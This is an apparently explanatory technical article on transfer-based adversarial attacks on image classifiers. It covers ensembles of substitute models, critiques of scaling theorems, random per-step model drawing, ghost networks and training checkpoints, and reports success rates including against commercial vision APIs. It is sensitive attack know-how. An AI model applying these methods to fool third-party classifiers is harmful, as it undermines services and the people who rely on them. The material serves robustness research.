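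The test on Clarifai used 100 targeted examples from VGG-16 and 100 from the ensemble of every model except ResNet-152. Clarifai gave labels close to the target for 18% of the ensemble's examples and 2% of VGG-16's. It gave labels unrelated to the correct one for 76% of the ensemble's examples and 57% of VGG-16's. In a separate untargeted attack, most examples from both VGG-16 and the ensemble also succeeded.

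This comparison favours the ensemble in two ways. Its targeted examples had an RMSD of about 31, compared with about 24 for VGG-16's. The difference probably had little effect on the 18%, since extra distortion hadn't helped single substitutes produce the chosen label on the five known models, but it may account for part of the gap between 76% and 57%. VGG-16 may also have been a poor choice of substitute. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, 62.7% of targeted examples transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, but only 11.2% transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-50.

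Zhao and colleagues got a similar result on Google Cloud Vision with four unrelated substitutes. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 16, the service returned the target label, or one close to it, for 18% of 100 images. The correct label disappeared from its answers for 51%.

### Whether targeted attacks need an ensemble

The 2016 experiment is strong evidence that an ensemble helps targeted attacks. With the same optimiser and nearly the same distortion, attacks built on four substitutes succeeded many times as often as attacks built on any single one. The experiment is weaker evidence that targeted attacks need an ensemble, because a better attack on one substitute can also succeed.

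Zhao and colleagues ran their attack for 300 steps, randomly resizing and padding the image at each step before computing the gradient. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the logit of the chosen label. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit is $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the label's probability, so it shrinks as the substitute becomes confident. With the logit loss, this gradient is constant. Using ResNet-50 as the only substitute, 72.5% of targeted examples transferred to DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, compared with 42.6% using cross-entropy. Both figures are far above the 0% to 5% for single substitutes in 2016, even though Zhao and colleagues used smaller perturbations.

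An ensemble still improved this stronger attack, especially under a small budget. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with four ResNets raised the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 99.4% at a budget of 16, and from 44.5% to 92.6% at a budget of 8. Even closely related models, such as these ResNets, can therefore add a great deal. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) also found that ensembles did much better than single models.

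Using several substitutes doesn't make up for a weak attack, however. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks produced the chosen label less than 1% of the time on each of four vision transformers, which use a newer architecture. An attack that used ResNet-50 as its only substitute, but learned which image transformations to apply at each step, succeeded 41.5% to 93.6% of the time on the same four models.

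For untargeted attacks, the 2016 results are only weak evidence that an attacker needs more than one substitute, but those attacks used unusually large distortions. At the ordinary budget of 16, Wang and colleagues used the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone and fooled the four vision transformers on 14.5% to 28.1% of images. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 raised this to 32.2% to 67.5%.

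## The statistical argument for more substitutes, and its limits

The theory behind large ensembles treats a transfer attack as a machine-learning problem. Someone who trains a classifier adjusts its parameters to fit a sample of images and hopes that it also works on new images. An attacker adjusts a perturbation to fit a sample of models and hopes that it also works on a new model. Dong and colleagues drew this comparison in 2017, and Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, spelled it out:

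| Training a classifier | Crafting a transfer attack |
|---|---|
| Training images | Substitute models |
| Parameters of the classifier | Pixel values of the adversarial example |
| Test images | Target model |

A classifier overfits when it does well on its training images and badly on new ones. A perturbation can overfit in the same way, by fooling the model it was optimized on but not others. The plain ten-step attack by Dong and colleagues always fooled its substitute but fooled the target less than a quarter of the time. Overfitting is unsurprising here, since the attack could adjust about 268,000 pixel values and had only one model to fit.

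The usual way to reduce overfitting is to add training data, which here means more substitutes. But people train classifiers on thousands or millions of images, while most attackers use a handful of models. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that such small samples can't give a satisfying theoretical guarantee. They instead looked for perturbations that lie close to a local optimum of each substitute and around which the loss changes slowly, because both properties should help even with a small ensemble.

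### How fast the perturbation approaches the best one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived a rate from the analogy in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who attacked five ImageNet classifiers in 2016.) They consider targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a low loss for the chosen label.

Let $L(x)$ be the average loss over the whole population of models that the attacker might face, and let $x^*$ be the image within the budget that minimises it. The attacker can't compute $L$, so they minimise the average loss over $T$ substitutes and get $\hat{x}$. Theorem 1 assumes that the substitutes are independent draws from the population and that $\hat{x}$ approaches $x^*$ as $T$ grows. Then, as $T \to \infty$,

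$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat{x} - x^*) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; H^{-1} C H^{-1}\big)$$

$$T\,\big(L(\hat{x}) - L(x^*)\big) \to \tfrac{1}{2}\|S\|_2^2, \qquad S \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; H^{-1/2} C H^{-1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $x^*$, which describes how sharply the loss curves. $C$ is the covariance of the individual models' gradients at $x^*$, which describes how much the models disagree.

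The distance to the best perturbation shrinks at rate $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the excess loss at rate $1/T$. At $x^*$, the models' gradients average to zero over the population, but their average over $T$ substitutes has size about $1/\sqrt{T}$. This nonzero average shifts $\hat{x}$ away from $x^*$ by a proportional distance. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the excess loss is proportional to $1/T$. Four times as many substitutes should therefore halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

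(The main text of the paper prints the exponents of $H$ in the last formula as $+1/2$, but its appendix has $-1/2$, which is correct. If every loss doubles, the excess must double too, and with $+1/2$ it would grow eightfold.)

The theorem covers only the excess over $L(x^*)$. If even the best perturbation within the budget fails on many models, more substitutes can't fix that. $L$ is also an average, so a low value doesn't guarantee success on any particular target.

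### Whether the conditions hold

Public models are not independent draws. Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 64 classifiers, 31 of them from just five families: eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets, five ResNets and five ViTs. All but two had only standard ImageNet training. The researchers acknowledge that such models don't strictly meet the assumption of independent draws, and they treat the theorems as a sign of convergence, not as directly linked to their measurements.

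Picking models at random from this pool makes the draws closer to independent, but $\hat{x}$ approaches the best perturbation for the pool. Using all 64 models eliminates sampling error with respect to the pool, but does not remove any difference between the pool and the target. The researchers deliberately introduced such a difference when they tested their ensembles, by choosing targets whose architectures differed from those of the substitutes.

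The theorem also requires the optimum $x^*$ to lie strictly inside the budget, because the proof sets the gradient there to zero. If a larger budget would lower the loss further, the optimum lies on the edge, where the gradient is not zero. This seems to be the usual case. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, targeted attacks from a single substitute succeeded far more often at a budget of 16 than at 8.

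At the edge, many pixel values are at the limit the budget allows. A small error in the averaged gradient doesn't move such a pixel unless it flips the gradient's sign, which sends the pixel to the opposite limit. The result therefore depends on how often the substitutes get the sign right. Suppose that any two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.02, as in the earlier calculation, and that this agreement is spread evenly over the pixels. For each pixel, the population's average gradient is then one seventh of the standard deviation between models. If the models are independent and their differences follow a normal distribution, one substitute gives the same sign as the whole population for 56% of pixels. Four substitutes do so for 61%, 16 for 72% and 64 for 87%. Each fourfold increase in substitutes therefore improves sign agreement by more than the last. Under Theorem 1, each fourfold increase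 removes less excess loss than the last. This calculation covers a single step under invented conditions, but it shows that the rate in Theorem 1 needn't apply to ensembles of realistic size.

Finally, $\hat{x}$ is the exact minimiser, which a real attack with a few dozen steps may not reach. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that, with the plain momentum attack, the gradients of many substitutes increasingly cancelled one another until the optimisation stalled.

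### The step to Theorem 2

Theorem 2 simplifies the result by claiming that $C = H$ when the loss is cross-entropy. The matrices then cancel, and the expected excess loss for large $T$ becomes

$$\frac{D}{2T}$$

where $D$ is the number of input values. Liu and colleagues (2024) assert the equality without proving it. Statisticians know a similar result, the information matrix equality, but it averages over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. In an attack the label is fixed, and the average runs over models.

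To check whether the equality still holds, let $p_f(x)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to the chosen label, so that its loss is $\ell_f = -\log p_f$. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell_f = \nabla \ell_f \nabla \ell_f^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p_f}{p_f}$$

Now average both sides over the population at $x^*$. The left side becomes $H$. The first term on the right becomes $C$, because the average gradient is zero. So

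$$H = C - \mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\frac{\nabla^2 p_f}{p_f}\right]$$

and the equality holds only if the last average is zero. When the labels come from the model's own probabilities, it is zero, because the probabilities of all labels sum to one and their second derivatives therefore sum to zero. With a fixed label, nothing makes it vanish.

A population of identical models is a counterexample. One substitute is enough to find $x^*$ exactly, so the excess loss is zero for every $T$. The gradients don't vary, so $C = 0$, while $H$ is positive if the loss curves upward in every direction at the minimum. Theorem 2 still gives an expected excess of $D/(2T)$.

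The size of this expression is another warning. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $D = 150{,}528$ input values, so with 64 substitutes the expected excess loss is

$$\frac{150{,}528}{2 \times 64} = 1{,}176$$

Liu and colleagues (2024) give 0 to 10 as the usual range of the loss. A model that assigned equal probability to all 1,000 labels would have a loss of 6.9, and bringing the expected excess down to 6.9 would take about 10,900 substitutes. Attacks work with far fewer, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many are enough. Even without the mistaken equality, the theorem describes what happens when substitutes far outnumber input values, and 64 substitutes is far fewer than 150,528 input values. The researchers found that the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of $T$, which neither theorem predicts.

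### A bound that allows dependence

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, dropped the assumption of independence. They consider untargeted attacks, so the attacker now wants a high loss. Their transferability error is the amount by which the attacker's perturbation falls short of the best one, in average loss over the population:

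$$TE = L(x^*) - L(\hat{x})$$

Here $x^*$ maximises the population's average loss and $\hat{x}$ maximises the ensemble's. The error is at most twice the largest gap between these two averages on any input. This is because $\hat{x}$ has the highest ensemble average, so its population average can be lower than that of $x^*$ only if the ensemble average overestimates the population average at $\hat{x}$, underestimates it at $x^*$, or both.

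They then split the error into parts. For a classifier $f$ with two labels, $-1$ and $1$, and squared-error loss, the average loss on any input is

$$L(x) = \underbrace{(\bar{f}(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

where $\bar{f}(x)$ is the population's average output. Vulnerability measures how wrong the models are on average, and diversity measures how much their outputs vary. The transferability error is $L(x^*)$ minus both terms. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose strong and diverse substitutes.

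That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Both terms describe the outputs of the whole population on one adversarial example. The choice of substitutes affects them only through the perturbation the attack produces.

A higher average loss also doesn't always mean more successful attacks. Suppose the correct label is 1 and every model outputs $-0.5$. All of them are wrong, with a vulnerability of 2.25 and no diversity. Now suppose half of them output $-2$ and the other half output 1. The average output is still $-0.5$, so vulnerability stays at 2.25, but diversity rises to 2.25 and the average loss doubles to 4.5. The transferability error has fallen, but half the models now classify the image correctly.

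Yao and colleagues note that vulnerability and diversity trade off against each other, and that researchers disagree about how diverse the substitutes should be. Some ensemble attacks make the substitutes more varied, while others reduce the differences between the substitutes' gradients.

Their main theorem bounds the transferability error. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$TE \le 4R_T + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{T}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

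The loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, and $\alpha$ can be any number above 1. $R_T$ measures how easily an input can overfit the ensemble. To compute it, one assigns each substitute a plus or a minus at random and finds how well a single input can produce a high loss on the pluses and a low loss on the minuses. For fully connected networks, the researchers show that $R_T$ is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$ times a constant that grows with the size of the weights. $H_\alpha$ (not the curvature matrix $H$) measures dependence among the substitutes. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.

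The bound is therefore lower for ensembles that are larger, less interdependent and made of simpler models, but it is again too large to be useful. With independent substitutes, $\alpha = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is about $13\beta/\sqrt{T}$, or $6.5\beta$ for four substitutes. The error can't exceed $\beta$, so the bound is uninformative for up to 170 substitutes, even if $R_T$ is zero. The most favourable choice of $\alpha$ lowers this threshold only to about 91.

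Dependence makes matters far worse. In a simplified example, Yao and colleagues suppose that each model has $t$ possible parameter settings and that dependence in effect fixes $k$ of the $T$ models. The square-root term then becomes

$$\sqrt{18\beta^2 \ln t \cdot \frac{k}{T} + \frac{36\beta^2}{T}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}}$$

If $k$ grows more slowly than $T$, the bound still shrinks to zero. If $k$ is a constant share of $T$, the first part never shrinks, so the bound levels off. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has $\ln t \approx 22$ million, so even with one fixed model, the bound would need about 400 million substitutes to fall below $\beta$. The researchers note that the true dependence term may be smaller than this estimate. The example shows how dependence could limit an ensemble, but it doesn't measure the effect on a real one.

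### What the experiments tested

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small classifiers on each of three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The classifiers covered six designs, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. The target was a ResNet-18, and the attacks used up to 18 substitutes at once.

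Adding substitutes consistently raised the success rate. However, the researchers added fully connected networks first and convolutional networks afterwards. The target was also a convolutional network, so part of the gain may come from the later substitutes being more similar to it, not from the number of substitutes.

The experiments give little evidence that diversity among the substitutes matters. The variance of the models' outputs was about a tenth of the loss as the attack took more steps. As the ensemble grew on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term, and it sometimes fell while the success rate rose. Varied substitutes may still be useful, because the variance measures disagreement about the finished adversarial example, and substitutes with very different weaknesses may all misclassify an image that the attacker has optimised against all of them.

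The advice to use simpler models holds only up to a point. When the researchers capped the size of the weights, average accuracy under attack was 92% with the tightest cap, 78% with a moderate one and 80% with the loosest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the simplest models produced the weakest attacks.

### Why returns can level off

Dependence is plausible because, according to Yao and colleagues, models trained on similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. The way attackers choose substitutes may increase it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model* (2026) argues that researchers often pick substitutes by intuition or at random and end up with models that rely on similar features.

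A standard formula from statistics illustrates what this could cost. Suppose that each substitute gives a noisy estimate of some quantity, with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two estimates have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\right)$$

Averaging removes the second part but not the first, because an error that all substitutes share doesn't cancel. The table gives the variance as a multiple of $\sigma^2$, using invented correlations rather than ones measured from attacks.

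| Substitutes | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.475 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.344 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.114 | 0.311 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

With a correlation of 0.3, four substitutes remove more than half of the variance, and going from 16 to 64 removes only another 3% of the original amount. Adding more substitutes can never reduce the variance below 30% of the original, the level that 3.3 independent substitutes would give. Five substitutes with a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to 28%.

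The same factor applies to the excess loss in Theorem 1 if the substitutes' gradients at $x^*$ are correlated in this way. Going from 16 to 64 substitutes would cut the excess by three quarters if they were independent, but by less than a tenth if the correlation were 0.3.

An attacker might therefore gain more from choosing dissimilar models than from adding similar ones. The 2026 work on physical attacks takes this approach with object detectors, measuring similarity by the cosine between gradients. It starts with the least similar pair of models in a pool, then repeatedly adds the model whose closest match in the ensemble is least similar to it, until the ensemble reaches the required size.

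But similar gradients help the attacker when the similarity comes from something the target shares. The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between the substitutes' errors, meaning the ways they depart from what the attacker is trying to estimate. The cosine between two substitutes' gradients can't distinguish shared errors from similarity that the target also shares, so it can't be used to determine $\rho$.

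The earlier calculation with a cosine of 0.02 covers the favourable case, in which the target shares everything the substitutes have in common. Returns still level off because no ensemble can reveal what is unique to the target, but this happens much later. The cosine between the ensemble's gradient and the target's can't rise above 0.14, the square root of 0.02. Four substitutes reach 27% of that limit, 16 reach 50% and 64 reach 75%. An attacker with 16 substitutes may therefore have little to gain from adding more, or may have reached only half the achievable cosine, depending on what the substitutes share.

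## Cutting the cost of many substitutes

Ensemble attacks typically use fewer than five substitutes, because each extra one requires more training, memory and gradient computation. Attackers have found ways to avoid much of this overhead.

### What each extra substitute costs

An attacker doesn't need to train substitutes when suitable models are already public. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used twenty ready-made ImageNet classifiers from public PyTorch collections. For a specialised task or a private dataset, there may be no public models. The attacker then has to find labelled data and train every substitute, which is likely to take more resources than any other part of the attack.

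Storing all twenty classifiers took only about a fifth of the memory on a 24 GB graphics card. Most of the memory in an attack goes to the intermediate values that a network keeps while computing a gradient. Attacking four models at once took 14 to 23 GB, depending on the attack method. An attacker short of memory can compute the gradients one model at a time and add them up. This takes no extra gradient computations if the attack averages losses. If it averages logits, each model has to process the image once beforehand, because every gradient depends on the averaged logits.

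The remaining problem is running time. The number of gradients an attack computes is roughly the number of models per step, times the number of steps, times the number of altered copies of the image that the method uses. Yang and colleagues' timings for four models, ten steps and 1,000 images fit this estimate well. The momentum attack uses one copy and took 5.4 minutes. A method with five rescaled copies took 27.3 minutes, and variance tuning, which samples 20 extra points around the image, took 113.7 minutes.

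### Drawing different models at every step

An ordinary ensemble attack uses the same substitutes from the first step to the last. Yang and colleagues dropped this restriction in their Selective Ensemble Attack. Given $s$ available models, the attacker repeats the following $T$ times:

1. Draw $m$ different models at random from the $s$ available.
2. Run the current image through them and average their logits.
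3. Compute the gradient of the loss of that average, rescale it to a fixed size and add it to the running sum of earlier gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by $\varepsilon/T$ in the direction given by the sign of the sum, staying within the budget.

Only the random draw distinguishes this from the momentum attack on a fixed ensemble. A particular model misses one draw with probability $1 - m/s$ and misses all $T$ draws with probability $(1 - m/s)^T$. The expected number of different models that the attack uses is therefore

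$$n = s\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{s}\right)^T\right)$$

An attack that randomly picks four of 20 available models at each of ten steps uses $20(1 - 0.8^{10})$, or about 17.9, different models on average. It computes 40 gradients per image, as many as with four fixed models. Each of the 20 models is used in two of the ten steps on average.

The main test used untargeted attacks with a budget of 16 against two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four models with defences. The table gives the average success rates of five attack methods over these eight targets. All five methods build on gradient steps, and the second and third also shift or randomly resize the image.

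| Attack method | Four fixed models | Four drawn at each step | All twenty at each step | Minutes with four fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Translation | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 5.5 |
| Random resizing | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% | 5.5 |
| Variance tuning | 85.9% | 91.9% | 96.4% | 113.7 |
| PGN (seeks flat regions of high loss) | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 193.9 |

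With the momentum attack, drawing a new set of four models at each step achieved about three quarters of the improvement from using all twenty. Yang and colleagues estimate that using all twenty takes about five times as much computation, based on the number of models rather than a timed run.

The method resembles ordinary classifier training, which computes each update from a small random batch of images instead of the whole training set, except that the batch here consists of models. The momentum attack suits this approach because, at the setting used here, its running sum gives every earlier step the same weight, so by the last step it contains gradients from most of the pool.

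A smaller test, with a pool of only four models, supports this explanation. The momentum attack succeeded 40.6% of the time with three fixed models and 45.2% with all four. Drawing three of the four at each step also gave 45.2%, and drawing two gave 44.4% in little more than half the time. The number of different models used over the whole attack mattered more than the number used in any one step.

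Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity between successive steps, which they measure by the cosine between gradients. Their measurements hardly support this, since the average cosine fell only from 0.0023 to 0.0022 when the pool grew from three models to four.

### How good the four fixed models were

The 72.6% depends on which fixed set of four models the attacker uses. Yang and colleagues also tested other sets of four with the same attack. All these tests include the same six targets (the two transformers and the four defended models), so the averages over those six are comparable.

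| Substitutes, with the momentum attack | Average success on six targets |
|---|---|
| Four models taken over from earlier work | 34.1% |
| Four VGGs | 55.2% |
| Four ResNets | 65.6% |
| The four fixed models in the main test | 66.7% |
| Four dual path networks (DPNs) | 67.4% |
| Four DenseNets | 69.9% |
| One each of ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and DPN | 71.9% |
| Four drawn from twenty at each step | 85.3% |
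| All twenty at each step | 91.2% |

The pool of twenty contained the set with one model from each family, which did about five points better than the fixed four in the main test. So the main comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of random drawing, but a gap of 13 points remains.

The choice of models could matter more than their number. The four models from earlier work, apparently three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152, did less than half as well as the best set of four. Switching from the worst set of four to the best helped about twice as much as going from the best set to all twenty models. Random drawing is useful partly because an attacker who can't tell good substitutes from bad ones no longer has to rely on just four.

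Drawing models at random also did better than several methods that combine four fixed models in more elaborate ways. In the main test with the momentum attack, random drawing reached 88.4% in 5.9 minutes, compared with 73.8% in 88.7 minutes for AdaEA and 80.4% in 92.9 minutes for SMER, which learns the ensemble weights by reinforcement learning. Random drawing needs access to the whole pool, though, so it's a fair alternative only where the additional models are readily available.

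These times assume that all twenty models stay on the graphics card. Loading one takes about 3.7 seconds, so replacing four models after each of nine steps would add 133 seconds. That delay is small if the attacker puts all 1,000 images through each step before changing models, but large for a single image. With loading included, drawing two models per step still succeeded 82.4% of the time, and it took 5.3 minutes and used 11.2 GB. Four fixed models took 5.4 minutes and used 18.4 GB.

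Drawing models without replacement raised success slightly, from 83.5% to 85.5%. An attacker who draws two of the twenty models per step and puts them back each time uses about 13 different models in ten steps, while drawing without replacement uses all twenty. Choosing models by an optimisation procedure gave 83.0%, no better than drawing at random with replacement.

### Where the gains shrink

When Yang and colleagues averaged more of the twenty models at every step, success against the eight targets kept rising, but more slowly towards the end. They found a similar pattern when they held the number per step at four and enlarged the pool from 4 to 40 models, with most of the gain coming by 20.

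That second slowdown occurs partly because ten steps with four models each allow only 40 draws. The expected number of different models used rises from 4 to 17.9 when the pool grows from 4 to 20 models, but only to 26.1 when it grows to 40. An attack with more steps might benefit from a larger pool.

Extra models also raise the success rate less when the attack is better. Going from four fixed models to all twenty added 20.6 percentage points with the momentum attack but only 4.7 with PGN. Much of this difference arises because PGN's success rate was already close to 100% with four models. The extra models still removed nearly as large a share of the remaining failures with PGN (66%) as with momentum (75%).

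Where models are free, adding them can take much less time than using a better attack. Twenty models with the momentum attack reached 93.2% success and would take about 27 minutes, if they need five times as long as four models. Four fixed models with PGN reached 92.9% and took 194 minutes. But some improvements to the attack add almost no time. Randomly resizing the image before each gradient, for example, raised success with four fixed models from 72.6% to 86.5%, nearly as much as drawing the models from a pool of twenty.

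### Why twenty models did not cancel each other out

Yang and colleagues averaged twenty models with the plain momentum attack and did not have the problem of cancelling gradients that Liu and colleagues (2024) had in their 64-model study. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' main attacks were untargeted, so each model could err in its own way, while the attacks Liu and colleagues studied were targeted.

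The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much this matters even with four substitutes. At a budget of 16, a plain untargeted ensemble attack fooled each of its four substitutes at least 99.4% of the time. Even with 300 steps instead of ten, a plain targeted attack on the same four produced the chosen label only 40.4% of the time on VGG-16, compared with at least 98.9% on each of the other three.

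A perturbation budget of 16 also makes it easier to combine the different changes needed to fool different models. In Zhao and colleagues' targeted tests, a smaller budget lowered success even with four closely related substitutes.

The method of averaging may have helped too. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of model $i$'s logits with respect to the pixels, $p_i$ the probabilities that the model gives to the labels, and $e_y$ the vector with 1 for the label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The two ensemble gradients are

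$$\text{losses: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_i J_i^\top (p_i - e_y), \qquad \text{logits: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_i J_i^\top (\bar{p} - e_y)$$

where $\bar{p}$ are the probabilities computed from the averaged logits. When an untargeted attack averages losses, a model that still gives the correct label 99% has a $p_i - e_y$ close to zero and contributes almost nothing. The models that already err dominate the gradient, although the attacker has no more to gain from them. Averaging logits, as Yang and colleagues did, multiplies every model's derivatives by the same factor, so the models that still resist keep their influence.

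No experiment has separated these explanations. Yang and colleagues ran one test of targeted attacks, in which drawing three of four models at each step raised average success on four adversarially trained models from 22.1% to 33.1%. Four models are too few to show whether twenty would conflict. The paper defines success only as misclassification, so it is unclear whether these percentages count only the chosen label or any wrong one.

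### Many variants of one trained network

An attacker without a public pool can try to get several substitutes from a single trained model. The cheapest way requires no further training at all. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, randomly disturb a finished network each time they compute a gradient. In networks without skip connections, they switch off a small random share of the internal values at every layer, a technique called dropout. A ResNet is a chain of blocks, each of which adds its output $F(x)$ to its own input $x$, and there they rescale the input by a random factor:

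$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

For ResNet-50, $\Lambda$ is 0.22, which lowers the network's ordinary accuracy by about ten points. The attack uses a new variant at each step, so ten steps use ten variants but take no more computation than ten steps on the original network.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 8 and the momentum attack, attacks built on the original ResNet-50 fooled other models 29.4% of the time. A single fixed variant reached only 17.4%, because the disturbance makes it a worse network. Ten variants, one per step, reached 39.4%. Using ten new variants at every step, a hundred in all, reached 50.6% but took ten times the computation.

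Li, Bai and colleagues also trained two more ResNet-50s from scratch. Attacking all three together succeeded 46.8% of the time, averaged over nine models including the original ResNet-50. Attacking thirty variants of one ResNet-50, three per step, raised the success rate to 52.5% with a third of the training and the same number of gradients. Taking the thirty variants from all three networks raised it only to 54.3%. This suggests that an attacker gains little by paying to train the same design again.

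Three other methods use some training. Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV) continues training a finished model at a high learning rate, so that its weights vary, and saves copies along the way. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes the model once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then samples substitutes from that distribution. Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes a single substitute so that its gradients better follow the distribution of the data.

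Wang and colleagues tested all of these at a budget of 16, so they can be compared with a true ensemble of four architectures. Judging by the success rates, they appear to have run the ghost, LGV and MBA attacks on ResNet-50 alone. The table averages their results by type of target.

| Substitutes | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
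| Ghost variants | 66.5% | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| LGV copies | 91.2% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| MBA samples | 98.6% | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned with DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception v3 | (its own substitutes) | 54.4% | 50.4% |

The ghost variants improved attacks on other convolutional networks but made almost no difference against transformers. Li, Bai and colleagues had found that the variants' outputs differed from one another at least as much as those of separately trained ResNet-50s. Evidently, the variants can differ this much without sharing the weaknesses of a different architecture.

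MBA did better than the plain four-model ensemble, especially in targeted attacks, where it produced the chosen label on the four transformers 14.8% to 68.5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the ensemble. DRA used just one fine-tuned network, yet it beat the ensemble by a wide margin and did better than MBA on the transformers and defences. Fine-tuning, rather than the number of samples, may therefore account for much of MBA's success. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing categories of attack directly, since an attacker can combine them.

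### Saving checkpoints during training

An attacker who has to train a model anyway can save many versions of it during training, called checkpoints, using only extra disk space. Li, He and colleagues use these checkpoints as an ensemble in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (CVPR 2025).

They choose checkpoints by the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on separate validation images. A large gap indicates overfitting. After discarding checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final level, they give checkpoint $t$ the weight

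$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k\, g_t}}{\sum_j e^{-k\, g_j}}$$

where $g_t$ is its accuracy gap and $k = 1$. They then take the highest-weighted checkpoints until the weights add up to 98%. From a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), this leaves about 40. The attack averages their gradients equally.

The comparison ensemble consisted of ResNet-18, Inception v3 and two small vision transformers. All attacks used ten plain gradient steps and a budget of 16.

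| Substitutes | Four convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four architectures | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| About 40 ResNet-18 checkpoints | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Four of those checkpoints, drawn at each step | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| Checkpoints of a small vision transformer | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints of both networks | 91.1% | 61.8% |

The comparison in the second row favors the checkpoints, because they required about ten times as many gradients as the four architectures. In the third row, both ensembles use the same number of models per step, and the checkpoints of one small network still did far better against convolutional targets but worse against transformers.

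Attack success rose as Li, He and colleagues added the best-ranked checkpoints and fell when they added the most overfitted ones. Their selection averaged 61.2% success over the eight targets, compared with 48.9% or 54.3% for checkpoints chosen at random, depending on the sampling method.

The results on CIFAR-10 also raise doubt about how much the number of models matters. Attacks using four fully trained models of different designs succeeded 91.7% of the time. Using ten of each design, 40 in all, raised the rate to 98.2%, but checkpoints from a single training run reached 99.9%. All of these rates are close to the maximum, partly because a perturbation budget of 16 is large for such small images.

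This matters most to an attacker with little data. Attacks using a ResNet-18 trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images still succeeded 98.4% of the time against targets trained on the other 45,000. When the ResNet-18's training images came from a different collection with the same ten classes, the rate was 98.2%. The attacker needs labelled examples of the right task, but apparently not the target's own training data. The attacker could also get labels by querying the target.

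### A substitute can be too well trained

The checkpoints' success has a simpler precedent in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020), which compared single substitutes at different points in their training. The fully trained model was the version with the lowest validation loss, and the undertrained model was an earlier version with a higher loss. The attacks used CIFAR-10 images and changed pixel values by up to 5% of the brightness range.

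The five target models classified 15.6% to 26.6% of images correctly when the momentum attack used a fully trained ResNet-18, but only 2.2% to 5.6% when it used a version of the same model from earlier in training. In one test between two ResNet-18s, the best versions came from epochs 20 to 40 of a 90-epoch run, so stopping early would also have saved more than half of the training. For all but one attack method, the best epoch was the same for every target, so an attacker can find it by testing on their own models, without contacting the target.

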